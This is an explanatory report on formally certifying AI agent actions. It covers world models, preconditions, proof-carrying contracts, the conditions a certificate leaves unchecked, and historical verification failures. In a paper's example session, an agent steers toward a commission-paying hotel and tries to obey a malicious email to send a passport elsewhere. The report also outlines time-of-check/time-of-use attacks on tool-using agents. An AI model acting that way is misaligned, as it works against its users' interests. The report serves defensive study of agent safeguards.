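# What a formally certified AI action leaves to be checked when it is used

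## What does a certificate for a single AI action prove, and under what conditions?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, instead of testing, to establish that a program or machine has a stated property. Computer scientists have applied it for years to compilers and operating-system kernels, where a rare bug can be very expensive. More recently, some researchers have proposed applying it to the actions of AI systems. Before an AI agent pays a bill, sends a file or changes lanes, the agent (or a helper program) would have to produce a machine-checkable proof, called a certificate, that this particular action is safe.

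Testing can show that an agent behaved well on ten thousand payments, while a proof covers the payment in question, including cases that nobody thought to test. However, a proof is always about a mathematical description of the world. An agent can prove that a 900-euro hotel booking keeps a family's trip under 2,000 euros given the prices in its records, but not that the hotel won't add a fee at the desk. A certificate therefore proves that an action is safe if certain conditions hold, and someone or something has to check that they do.

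### World model, specification, verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper, presents a general version of the idea. It calls an AI system guaranteed safe when the system comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects the world outside it. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the system, or a single output of it, meets the specification relative to the world model.

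In the formal version, a world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The modellers use a set rather than a single distribution so that they can leave open what they do not know. A specification takes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if it lies in some permissible range. In the strongest cases, the verifier proves that the probability of a violation is zero relative to the world model.

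That definition concerns whole policies, but the architecture can also check outputs one at a time. The verifier then sits between the AI and the world and lets through only the outputs it approves. The AI can stay a black box, because proving something about an action doesn't require knowing why a neural network proposed it.

Under the definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. It can leave out anything irrelevant. For a self-driving car, one of the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give, the model would cover the car's other components, the road users around it, the time of day and the weather. But relevance depends on the world, and modellers can misjudge it. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van is relevant even if the modellers left that possibility out.

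Where feasible, the model should also over-approximate, meaning it should allow everything that can really happen and more. A proof that holds in every future the model allows then also holds in the real one. But if the model is very permissive, little can be proved. For example, if pedestrians may appear anywhere at any speed, no moving car can be proved safe, and a parked one might not be either.

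Dalrymple and colleagues also use a toy example to show how a guarantee can account for doubt about the model. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and we have reason to believe the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably satisfies the specification relative to the model, we should believe that it will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an ε of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that lower bound is about 37%. The proof is correct in this example, so the 63% shortfall is due entirely to possible errors in the model.

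### One audit for many outputs

Part of this programme's appeal is economic. Thorough empirical testing is expensive, and developers would presumably have to pay for it again with each new AI system, which gives them a reason to test less thoroughly. Dalrymple and colleagues hope that some guaranteed-safe approaches will spread most of their costs over time. They expect that once good specifications and scalable proof methods exist, verifying another AI system against the same specifications would cost much less.

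That argument is about new AI systems, but it extends easily to new outputs of the same system, because a world model of a road or a payment network contains nothing about the inner workings of the agent that uses it. If domain experts have audited the model for one action, the same audit covers later actions, and all that remains for each one is to find a certificate and check it. Checking can take very little computation. The checker, the trusted program that accepts or rejects a certificate, can be as small as a few hundred lines of code, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

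The audit cannot establish in advance whether the model will describe the circumstances of the millionth action. Experts may have approved a good model of a dry road, but the road may be wet when the system acts. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time, and they want the relevant parts of the world model to be open to audit or monitoring while the system runs. Any checks that somebody has to repeat for each output therefore reduce the work saved by the shared audit, and the amount of rechecking depends on the conditions.

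### Preconditions and proofs that travel with the code

Computer science has had a notation for "if the conditions hold" since Tony Hoare's work of 1969. A Hoare triple, {P} action {Q}, means that if P is true when the action starts, and the action finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Take a withdrawal from a bank account:

{balance ≥ 100} withdraw 100 {balance ≥ 0}

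We find the precondition by working backwards from the requirement "new balance ≥ 0". The new balance is the old balance minus 100, so the old balance must be at least 100. This is the weakest precondition, the least that we have to require. The triple would still be true with the stricter precondition {balance ≥ 500}, but the bank could not then use it to prove that a customer with 200 would end with a balance of at least 0.

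A triple stays true when its precondition is false. With 50 in the account, the statement above is still a theorem, but it doesn't apply, and the withdrawal overdraws the account. The notation also has no way to represent other people's actions. If a standing order takes out 80 after a program reads the balance but before the money leaves, the precondition may be true at the reading and false at the withdrawal, even though the proof has no flaw.

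In 1997 George Necula's proof-carrying code applied this kind of reasoning to dealings between parties who do not trust each other. A computer, the consumer, receives a program from a producer about whom it has no assurance. The consumer has a safety policy. The producer supplies, along with the program, a proof that the program satisfies the policy, and the consumer checks the proof before running anything. As *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) puts it, this shifted the burden of proof from the host to the untrusted producer. The producer's honesty then stops mattering for the policy. A bogus proof fails the check, and a malicious producer who supplies a correct proof has thereby supplied a program that obeys the policy. (If the policy is a bad one, that is the consumer's problem.)

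Recent work extends this idea from programs to the actions of AI agents. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) keeps Necula's division of labour. The consumer sets a policy, and the agent supplies an action with a short cryptographic certificate, which the consumer can check without re-running the agent's whole computation or seeing all of its private data. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, the host does more of the work. The language model must write its intended action in a strictly typed format, and an SMT solver, which tests whether logical formulas can be satisfied, evaluates a formula that combines the current state, the action and the safety rules. If the system's record of the state is out of date, the solver will correctly evaluate the action against the old state instead of the current one.

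### From a guarantee about a model to a guarantee about a machine

The step from proof to reality has a general form, which Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, wrote down for cyber-physical systems, meaning systems such as cars and drones in which software controls physical equipment. They distinguish four things: the model m, the artifacts x that engineers used at design time (training data, calibration logs), the real system w, and the environment e that it meets in operation. A configuration u is all four together. An abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, is a property of the model and its artifacts. An operational guarantee, G, is a property of the real system in its real environment. An assumption A connects the two:

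(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ can be read as "satisfies". If the model satisfies the abstract guarantee, and the whole configuration satisfies the assumption, then the deployed system satisfies the operational guarantee.

A certificate supplies the first of the two terms on the left. The second concerns the relation between the model and a physical system on a particular day, so more work on the model alone cannot establish it. Li and colleagues give the example of "no distribution shift", the assumption that the observations a system makes in operation follow the same statistical distribution as the data engineers used to calibrate it. A correctly proved error bound for a vision system could stop applying on the first foggy morning if all the calibration data came from clear days.

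The implication in the formula runs only from the assumptions to the guarantee. When an assumption fails, the certificate no longer proves that the system is safe, but it doesn't prove that the system is unsafe either. A car with worn brakes, for example, will often still stop in time. Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a necessary condition for a guarantee to hold, which is a little confusing next to their own formula, because the assumption is necessary for the proof but not for the system to be safe.

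In 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on control, verification and runtime assurance, Li and colleagues counted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, or about four assumptions per paper. They left out claims too vague to be false, such as that the environment behaves reasonably. Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, and it often depended on where the system started. The papers frequently left assumptions about sensing and perception underspecified, and rarely stated their assumptions about neural components. These gaps matter for certifying AI systems, because the model gets its facts through sensing and the AI itself consists of neural components.

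### A current design: Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) sets out the whole structure for software agents that use tools. Its running example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange three nights away and a visa. The contract caps commitments at 2,000 euros, including fees. The agent may send the passport only to the designated consulate and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock, which holds the passport and a 300-euro escrow payment and controls every tool the agent can act through. The contract doesn't restrict how the agent reasons, but each tool call must carry a proof, written in the proof language Lean, that the call complies with the contract. A call runs only if its proof is accepted.

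In the paper's example session, an agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating, so the statement to be proved is false and the Airlock accepts no proof of it. The agent asks for a rating and receives a 5, then asks again and receives the same 5, because the Airlock keeps the first answer. It then chooses another hotel, rated 8, at 900 euros, and that call goes through. Later an email tells the agent to send the passport to an unknown address. The agent tries, but again there is no valid proof. The Airlock only checks proofs throughout and doesn't detect the commission or the malicious email.

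The agent writes the proof, but the Airlock writes the statement, so the agent cannot swap in something easier to prove. Each tool comes with a model D, which lists the states that may occur during a call with input i that starts in state s. The contract's constraints form a condition C on states, and the agent sees only a part of the state, its view v. For a call that starts at once, the agent has to prove the following for every active state s that satisfies C and fits the view v:

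some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′), and every s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C

This is a weakest precondition in the tradition of Hoare's work, taken over every state the agent cannot rule out. It is stricter than the bank example in three useful ways. The constraints have to hold throughout the call, not only at the end. The model D has to include changes that other people cause, such as a hotel's cancellation or a price that moves by up to an agreed amount per minute. The first half of the statement also requires that at least one outcome exists. Without that requirement, an agent could get approval for a call the model does not cover, because "every outcome is fine" is trivially true when there are no outcomes.

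As with the standing order, the state can change while an agent looks for a proof. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore have the agent name a number n, and the proof must cover every state that up to n of the Airlock's own control steps could produce from what the agent saw. If more than n steps have passed, the call does not run and the agent needs a new proof.

The guarantee applies directly to the state, which in this design means what the tools would report at a given moment. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the state satisfies the contract at every instant, for any agent and any sequence of requests, under four assumptions. The checker must accept only valid proofs. The tool models must cover every state that the tools and outside events can bring about. The Airlock must start the contract in a compliant state, and its control step must keep the state compliant between calls. Finally,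 the Airlock must run the algorithm as written.

However, a family cares more about what the hotel charges than about what the tools would report. Theorem 3 of the paper links the reports to the actual charge under two further assumptions.

Fidelity is the assumption that the state remains a true description of the world for as long as the contract runs, including in the middle of an operation. The description can be partial or cautious, so an entry of 900 euros for the hotel can count as faithful if the hotel charges 900 or less. If the hotel charges 980, the entry is no longer faithful, and every proof that relied on it is still correct but rests on a false record.

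Adequacy is the assumption that whenever a state satisfies the contract and accurately describes the world, the world is safe as the parties defined it. For the travel budget, this follows from simple arithmetic. Fidelity means that actual charges don't exceed recorded commitments, and the contract limits those commitments to 2,000, so actual charges are at most 2,000. In other cases, satisfying the contract may not be enough for safety. A contract might require a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so every call could obey it and the trip could still be useless. If the definition of safety also omits the dates, adequacy can be proved but doesn't rule out a useless trip.

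Given these two assumptions, the proof of Theorem 3 is short. By the earlier theorem, the state satisfies the contract at every instant, and by fidelity, it describes the world at every instant. Adequacy then implies that the world is safe at every instant until the contract closes. In Li and colleagues' terms, the accepted proofs supply the abstract guarantee, the six assumptions correspond to A, and safety in the world is the operational guarantee.

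Under the theorem, the checker verifies a statement about states and tool models for each call. Whoever sets up the deployment must establish that those models cover the real tools, that the records stay true and that the constraints protect what they should. Ciliberto and colleagues argue that these conditions need justification only once per system, before anyone has chosen an agent. If the agent is isolated, so that it can act only through the Airlock, then what a tool can do to the world does not depend on which agent requested it, and an argument about the tool holds for all agents, including hostile ones. They also propose packaging tools with their models and proofs as reusable modules, so that one proof about a payment routine could support many contracts with different budgets.

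The definitions and theorems are formalized in Lean, and the code is public. But Ciliberto and colleagues leave open how often agents would find the proofs they need in time, and at what total cost. They describe what an evaluation should measure but do not claim to have done one.

Fidelity may also stop being true after it has been justified, because it covers every future call and depends on people and companies outside the Airlock. The payment provider has to respect the spending limit on each instruction, and the hotel has to keep holding any booking that counts as "held". Ciliberto and colleagues accept that these properties must continue to hold, and they note that if a payment provider changes its access policy, someone has to review the arguments that depended on the old one. The Lean proofs would not reveal that a property had stopped holding. If the provider stopped enforcing its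 limits last night, the proof for a 900-euro booking would still go through this morning.

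## Which conditions are left over, and when must each be settled?

A correct proof can stop applying for reasons other than a change in a payment provider's policy. The conditions on a certificate fall into five classes, and the example of a braking vehicle can illustrate all five.

### The braking example

Suppose an AI system is driving a vehicle at 10 m/s (36 km/h) toward a parked truck 25 m ahead. The system proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second, after which the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s². During the half second, the vehicle covers 5.25 m and reaches 11 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 15.125 m (11²/8). The vehicle therefore stops after 20.375 m, which is 4.625 m short of the truck, 3.25 seconds after it started to accelerate.

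To get a general rule, write v for the current speed, A for the acceleration, b for the braking, and ε for the longest time that can pass before the controller acts again. The gap must be larger than

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the stopping distance from the current speed. The second is the distance the vehicle covers while it accelerates and then brakes back to that speed. With the numbers above, the sum is 12.5 + 7.875 = 20.375 m, as before.

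*Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Fulton, Hunt and colleagues, 2020) gives an equivalent condition for a car approaching a stop sign. A theorem prover can show that if the car accelerates only when the condition is true, it never passes the sign, however many decisions it makes. A learning system can then drive the car, with a small program that lets it brake at any time but tests the condition before each acceleration. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) had already proved the condition for robots that steer along arcs among stationary obstacles.

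Fulton and colleagues name three assumptions behind this kind of verification: the system knows the state of the world, at least within some error; the designer has a complete model of how every agent on the scene might act; and the designer's model of motion is accurate enough to predict what those actions do. These correspond roughly to this report's conditions on the initial state, unmodeled actors and the operating envelope. Two more conditions, freshness and faithful execution, become apparent once a real machine has to carry out the action.

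### Initial state

The initial-state condition requires the world to match the certificate's description when the action starts. Suppose the vehicle's sensor reports a gap of 25 m when the true gap is 20 m. The arithmetic is still correct, but the vehicle needs 20.375 m to stop, so it hits the truck at about 1.7 m/s. A smaller misreading would be harmless if the true gap were still above 20.375 m, and engineers can add a margin to that threshold to allow for sensor error.

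The gap and the speed have to be measured. Fulton and colleagues point out that a real car must work out the position of the stop sign from camera, radar or laser data, rather than receiving it as an input. Their system, FOSSIL, finds objects by comparing parts of an image with stored templates, then applies the safety condition to the resulting positions. They acknowledge that nothing in FOSSIL ensures that the template matching is robust. The component that chooses the action can stay a black box, but if another learned component measures the gap, the proof depends on that measurement being correct.

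Some initial states have no safe action. The stop sign theorem requires that the car can still stop when the controller takes over. At 10 m/s, this means a gap of at least 12.5 m. With a gap between 12.5 m and 20.375 m, the car can brake safely but can't accelerate first. Below 12.5 m, even full braking ends in a collision. Mitsch and colleagues avoid the problem by starting their robot at rest.

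### Operating envelope

The operating envelope is the range of circumstances the proof covers. In the example, it includes a road on which the vehicle can brake at 4 m/s². If the road is wet and the brakes achieve only 2.5 m/s², the vehicle needs 5.25 m + 11²/5 m = 29.45 m to stop. With a 25 m gap, it hits the truck at about 4.7 m/s (17 km/h), even if every sensor reading is accurate.

An envelope condition also has to hold for longer than a condition on the initial state. The condition on the gap applies only at the start, but the road must stay dry under the wheels for the whole 3.25 seconds. A vehicle can start on dry asphalt and reach a puddle just as it needs to brake.

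Mitsch and colleagues build this possibility into the model by multiplying the commanded acceleration or braking by a factor that can vary between 1 and a known minimum. They take the worst case, in which the robot accelerates on good ground and brakes on slippery ground. With a minimum factor of 0.625, which turns 4 m/s² into 2.5 m/s², their formula gives the same 29.45 m. A certificate based on that formula covers wet roads, but not ice. Somebody still has to establish that the vehicle is within this wider range of conditions.

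### Absence of unmodeled actors

The truck in the model never moves. Now suppose that the obstacle 25 m ahead is a pedestrian, who walks toward the vehicle at 1.5 m/s. In the 3.25 seconds before the vehicle stops, the pedestrian covers 4.875 m. Together they need 25.25 m, a quarter of a metre more than they have, and the vehicle is still moving at about 0.6 m/s when they meet. (At 1.4 m/s the pedestrian would have been fine.)

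One remedy is to include the pedestrian in the model. Mitsch and colleagues do this by letting obstacles move in any direction and change direction at any time, up to a maximum speed V. The required gap then includes the distance an obstacle can cover at speed V before the robot stops. This replaces the condition that nothing moves with the condition that nothing moves faster than V. If V is 1.5 m/s, a jogger at 3 m/s is outside the model, and the vehicle would have needed a gap of 30.125 m.

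The definition of safety also changes from one proof to the next. Among stationary obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues prove that the robot never collides with anything. Among moving ones, they prove passive safety: if there is a collision, the robot has already stopped. But a passively safe robot may stop where an oncoming vehicle cannot avoid it. To prevent this, the robot must leave others enough room to stop, so the proof of this stronger guarantee also needs their minimum braking power and maximum reaction time. For a robot that can see only part of its surroundings, Mitsch and colleagues instead narrow the guarantee, making obstacles outside its field of vision responsible for keeping clear.

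An unmodeled actor need not be physical. For a software agent with a budget, it could be a second program that spends from the same account. Ruling out all such actors, if that is possible, is harder than modeling the ones someone has thought of.

### Freshness

The freshness condition requires that nothing relevant changes between the check and the execution. The vehicle's own motion can violate it. Suppose the sensor correctly measures a gap of 25 m, and the system spends half a second finding and checking the proof while the vehicle continues at 10 m/s. By the time the vehicle starts to accelerate, the gap is 20 m, which is too short. The 25 m gap had 4.625 m to spare, which the vehicle covers in about 0.46 seconds, so the certificate is valid for only that long.

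Engineers can allow for a delay if they know its upper limit. In the model of Mitsch and colleagues, ε covers sensor and actuator delays, computing time, and the interval between decisions. In the braking example, the acceleration lasts for the whole of ε, so the calculation leaves no time for the checker to run.

Security researchers call this problem time of check to time of use. A program checks a file, somebody swaps the file, and the program then uses the new one. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for the same pattern in AI agents that call tools. They took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, chat, travel and office environments, and removed the tasks built around a different kind of attack and those with only one tool call, which left 66. They labelled 56 of these as vulnerable by hand, because an early call reads something, such as a calendar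 or an inbox, and a later call relies on it not having changed. The labels mark opportunities for trouble, not successful attacks, but they suggest that in most agent tasks the agent reads first and acts later.

In Lilienthal and Hong's chat environment, the average time between two such calls was 1.70 seconds. It fell to 0.07 seconds when they fused the two calls into a single operation, because the language model no longer had to interpret the first result before making the second call. A delay matters more when the world changes faster. A hotel price usually won't change in 1.7 seconds, but the vehicle travels 17 m in that time.

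It is also hard to tell automatically which outputs depend on freshness. Lilienthal and Hong asked GPT-4o to label risky pairs of tools from the tools' descriptions, and a monitor based on those labels caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark and 14% of those the agent planned itself. They attribute this to missing context, because whether a pair of calls is risky depends on what the user asked for. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of security research on coding agents, describes later work that also found the same race in ten open-source browser agents, where a web page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

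### Faithful execution

Faithful execution means that the system carries out the action in the certificate. Suppose the brake command arrives 0.3 seconds late, so that the vehicle accelerates for 0.8 seconds instead of 0.5. It covers 8.64 m in that time, reaches 11.6 m/s and needs another 16.82 m to stop, for a total of 25.46 m. The vehicle hits the truck even though the road is dry, the sensor is accurate and nobody has moved.

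In software, the equivalent condition is that the executed tool call has the same arguments as the one the checker accepted. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* includes a condition of this kind, requiring the Airlock to run its algorithm as written.

Departures from the certified action are not sharply separate from departures from the operating envelope. Worn brakes that deliver 2.5 m/s² produce the same 29.45 m as a wet road, and they could be counted as either. The distinction is still useful for deciding who has to check, since a mechanic in the garage can find worn brakes but not rain.

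### What published proofs assume

Some of these conditions appear in published proofs much more often than others. Li and colleagues surveyed 104 papers, of which 43 were on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance (methods for keeping a system safe while it operates). They analysed the papers by hand, first marking each guarantee, its supporting assumptions, and anything the paper said about what happens when an assumption fails. They searched for phrases such as "provided that" and "subject to" as well as the word "assume". They then gave each of the 423 assumptions one or more of 14 tags, sorted the tags into four categories, and had a sample of 10 to 20% coded twice to check consistency. The 321 guarantees were tagged separately, and safety accounted for 27% of those.

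Because an assumption can have several tags, the shares below are shares of 637 uses of a tag, and not of the 423 assumptions.

| Category | What it includes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Modeling | The choice of mathematical model, its accuracy, properties of neural networks | 53.8% |
| External constraints | Environment and other agents, human behavior, faults, fixed tools such as simulators | 19.0% |
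| Physical | Real-world dynamics, limits of actuators, starting states, timing | 18.7% |
| Interface and estimation | Sensing and perception | 8.5% |

These categories cut across the five classes. The tag for starting states and operating ranges accounts for 6.0% of the total, and the tag for environment and agents for 7.1%. Timing, sensing, perception and actuation are each below 6%. Freshness has no tag, and would presumably come under timing or sensing.

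Li and colleagues expected feasibility, meaning whether any acceptable path exists, to depend on the starting state. Ideally, they would want safety and robustness to hold across the whole operating range, but a notable share of claims about these properties also depended on where the system started. They don't consider such claims invalid, but they worry that two methods that both count as robust may cover entirely different starting regions, and that a user may assume a general guarantee that nobody proved.

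The braking example suggests that some of this dependence is unavoidable. No controller can save a vehicle that starts 5 m from a truck at 10 m/s, so a correct safety claim has to exclude that start. Li and colleagues go on to make a more useful demand, that papers describe the set of permitted starting states and report how the result changes when the set grows. For a certified action, that set determines what somebody has to measure before using the certificate.

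The gaps on perception are harder to excuse because missed obstacles and outdated detections are well-known causes of unsafe behavior. In the survey, perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions supporting safety than of those supporting feasibility or performance, and sensing assumptions were scarce for both safety and feasibility. Li and colleagues infer that many analyses take accurate sensing for granted. They also give an exception, a proof by Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay whose safety guarantee holds only if at most k of any m consecutive measurements are missing. Because the proof states this condition, an operator can check it by counting missing measurements.

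For practical reasons, Li and colleagues left research on human interaction, real-time scheduling and security out of their survey. These fields are the most likely to discuss pedestrians, delays and attackers, so the low counts for human behavior and timing partly reflect the choice of papers. The search terms probably also favored modeling and verification. The tag for the choice of mathematical model alone accounts for 35.5% of the total, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may include assumptions that belonged under sensing or perception. Some authors may also have omitted assumptions to save space. The figures cover only what researchers write down, and engineers who deploy a system may check much more.

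### Settling a condition early or late

People can settle some conditions once for the model, when experts audit the mathematics, and others once for each deployment, when an operator installs a particular system in a particular place. Somebody or something has to settle the rest for each output, just before the system acts. A condition that must be settled for each output is a side condition of that output's certificate. A condition that many certificates share because they come from the same installation is a deployment precondition.

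The braking formula can be divided this way. The theorems of Mitsch and colleagues hold for every permitted value of the symbols, so the formula needs only one audit. The values of A, b, ε and V depend on the vehicle and where it drives, so an operator can set them at installation. The speed and the gap are different for every action, so they must be checked each time.

On that basis, initial state and freshness are mainly matters for each output, while the operating envelope and faithful execution are mainly matters for each deployment. Unmodeled actors come up first with the model, since the modelers decide who is in it. But each class has parts that belong to the other times:

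| Condition | Once for the model | Once for each deployment | Once for each output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | Which quantities the proof needs | The largest error of the sensors | The current speed and gap |
| Operating envelope | How braking determines stopping distance | The weakest braking on permitted roads | The braking available on this stretch |
| No unmodeled actors | Whether obstacles can move, and how | The top speed of anything on the site | Who or what is nearby now |
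| Freshness | How the proof accounts for delay | The longest delay of sensors and computers | The age of this reading |
| Faithful execution | What the action means in the equations | Whether the controls obey commands | Whether this command is the certified one |

One can choose when to settle several of these conditions. Mitsch and colleagues note that b can stand for the minimum braking in the brakes' specification or for the braking achievable on the current terrain. Similarly, V can be the speed of the fastest obstacle that might ever appear, or a lower speed if only slow obstacles are around.

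Settling conditions early saves checks but reduces performance. Suppose an operator sets b to 2.5 m/s² once, to cover every wet road in the area. The vehicle then never has to check whether the road is wet, but it always needs 29.45 m. On a dry day it will not accelerate toward a truck 25 m away, although 20.375 m would be enough. If the vehicle instead checks the road before each action, it can use the shorter distance on dry days. However, it then needs a sensor that can tell wet from dry, and every certificate has one more side condition that can be wrong.

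An operator can sometimes avoid the extra distance by controlling the vehicle's surroundings. On a fenced test track with nobody inside, V can be zero, and the vehicle needs no extra distance for pedestrians. Dalrymple and colleagues note that how detailed a world model must be depends partly on its context of use. A model without pedestrians may be adequate behind the fence but useless on a high street, so auditors can't judge whether the model is adequate without knowing where the vehicle will drive.

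Other conditions, such as the gap to the next truck, cannot be settled at installation. An operator can set the longest permitted delay then, but the age of each reading must still be checked against that limit. A condition settled at installation must also be settled again when the installation changes. Brakes wear, and a software update can lengthen a delay from 0.4 to 0.5 seconds, which in the braking example is enough for an otherwise safe action to end in a collision.

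## What has happened when the conditions behind a verified system did not hold?

People do not always recheck an installation after it changes. In 1996 a new European rocket broke up on its first flight after its engineers reused navigation software from its slower predecessor. That case and three later ones show how a condition can fail unnoticed. Researchers had published formal proofs for two of the four, a group of distributed systems and the Wi-Fi protocol WPA2, so only those two are evidence about formal proofs. The rocket's engineers relied on an informal analysis, and nobody had proved anything in the fourth case, a set of AI evaluations in 2026.

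We know about all four cases because something went wrong or someone looked for faults. They can show that a kind of failure is possible and how the people who might have caught it missed it. We can't calculate a failure rate from them, because that would also require a count of the verified systems whose conditions held, and nobody holds inquiries into those systems.

### Ariane 5

The first flight of Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996, lasted about 40 seconds. The rocket had two inertial reference systems, which measure its orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, with one active and the other on standby, and their design was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

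Part of the software aligned the unit before launch. It computed a value called the horizontal bias, which is related to horizontal velocity, and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer. The conversion fails if the value exceeds 32,767, the largest number such an integer can hold. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), engineers had found seven variables that carried this risk and protected four of them. They left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

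The horizontal bias could not reach the limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 37 seconds after the main engine's ignition command, the bias exceeded the limit and the standby unit shut down. The active unit shut down about 0.05 seconds later and then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket broke up.

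The alignment function had no use after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running so that the crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the engineers kept the function so that the two rockets would have software in common. It would have switched itself off about ten seconds after the failure.

The condition that failed was part of the operating envelope, and several groups could have checked it. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier never tested the unit on that trajectory. The engineers who simulated complete flights had the trajectory, but in 1992 the project had decided to use simulated units in those tests, partly because it regarded the real ones as already fully qualified. As a result, neither set of tests ran the unit's real software on the trajectory.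 The unit's specification also did not list the restrictions on its use.

The launch revealed the fault. Investigators recovered both units from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, read their memories, and reproduced the failure in a simulation using the actual trajectory.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the original analysis was right for Ariane 4 and that the mistake was to reuse the software without stating precisely what it required. But the Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to study the unprotected variables, and it concluded that the designers had not fully understood which values the horizontal bias might take after lift-off. So the engineers' conclusion was true of Ariane 4, but it's unclear whether anyone had shown it to be true.

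Jézéquel and Meyer proposed writing the limit into the code as a precondition, `horizontal_bias <= Maximum_bias`. They thought this would probably have prevented the crash, mainly because any competent quality team would have compared the precondition with every use of the routine. Ken Garlington, a software engineer, disagreed. In *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997), he pointed out that their precondition applies to an integer, whereas the failure occurred while the software was converting a floating-point number into one, so the program would have failed before it reached the test. The precondition also has no lower limit, so it would accept negative numbers that don't fit in 16 bits.

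Those slips are easy to repair, although they suggest that writing the right condition is harder than it looks in hindsight. Garlington's more serious objection is that the supplier's reviewers would not have had the flight profile. They would have known from a perfect precondition which number to compare with the limit, but they couldn't have worked out that number for Ariane 5. He argued that testing the whole system would have exposed the fault without a change of programming language. Jézéquel later replied that the paper had been much less ambitious than Garlington took it to be.

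The Inquiry Board's recommendations support part of each position. The Board wanted engineers to identify the implicit assumptions in the code and make all restrictions on use explicit, as Jézéquel and Meyer did, but also wanted trajectory data in the specifications and real equipment in the system tests. A check during the flight would not have been enough by itself, because the software did detect the failed conversion and then shut down the processor, as specified.

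### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system spreads its data and work over several servers, which have to stay consistent even when messages get lost or a server crashes. The protocols that keep them consistent are hard to implement. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes whose developers had supplied machine-checked proofs. Two of them, IronFleet and Verdi, make a group of servers behave like a single machine. The third, Chapar, is a simple database that guarantees causal consistency, which roughly means that a user who can see a reply can also see the message it answers.

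Fonseca and colleagues read the code, specifications and documentation to find out what each system assumed, and then tested those assumptions. Their tools duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also tried bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

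| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A crash during a disk write leaves half an entry, and the server then crashes whenever it tries to recover |
| Specification | 2 | A test in a client program can never fail, because it repeats a condition that is already true |
| Verification tools | 3 | The proof checker's package mixes 32-bit and 64-bit files, so the prover does not start |

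The shim-layer bugs are the clearest examples of a sound proof whose conditions did not hold. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, a basic internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. If the network delivered an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite a newer value, and a user could then see a reply but not the message it answered. The developers responded that causal consistency is guaranteed if the communication properties stated in their semantics hold. That is true of the theorem, but their own network code did not provide those properties.

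Other conditions had never been written down. One Verdi server ran out of stack memory while helping another that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind. The function that failed was generated from verified code, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

With the specification bugs, the theorem may not prove what its users think it proves. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet so that it no longer filtered out repeated requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The original program ensured that each request took effect exactly once, but the specification did not require this, so the proof was valid but did not guarantee that property to users who expected it. IronFleet's developers said that they had known this and that their definition of correctness did not include the property. They did not accept that it was a bug, but they added a comment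 to the code to make the limit clear.

The tool bugs are worse for someone who relies on a certificate, because there may be no proof at all. IronFleet's build program read the verifier's summary and ignored a later message that the prover had crashed. After such a crash, it reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false. The incompatible files in the table could trigger this crash. The fault was in the program that read the results, and Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the core components that reason about proofs. They also report no case in which a tool bug made any of the three systems return wrong results.

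The developers were responsible for checking all these conditions, because they wrote the shim layers and specifications and chose the tools. Outside researchers found most of the bugs by reviewing the systems, though Verdi's developers independently fixed two of them during the study. Fonseca and colleagues then built tests for the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

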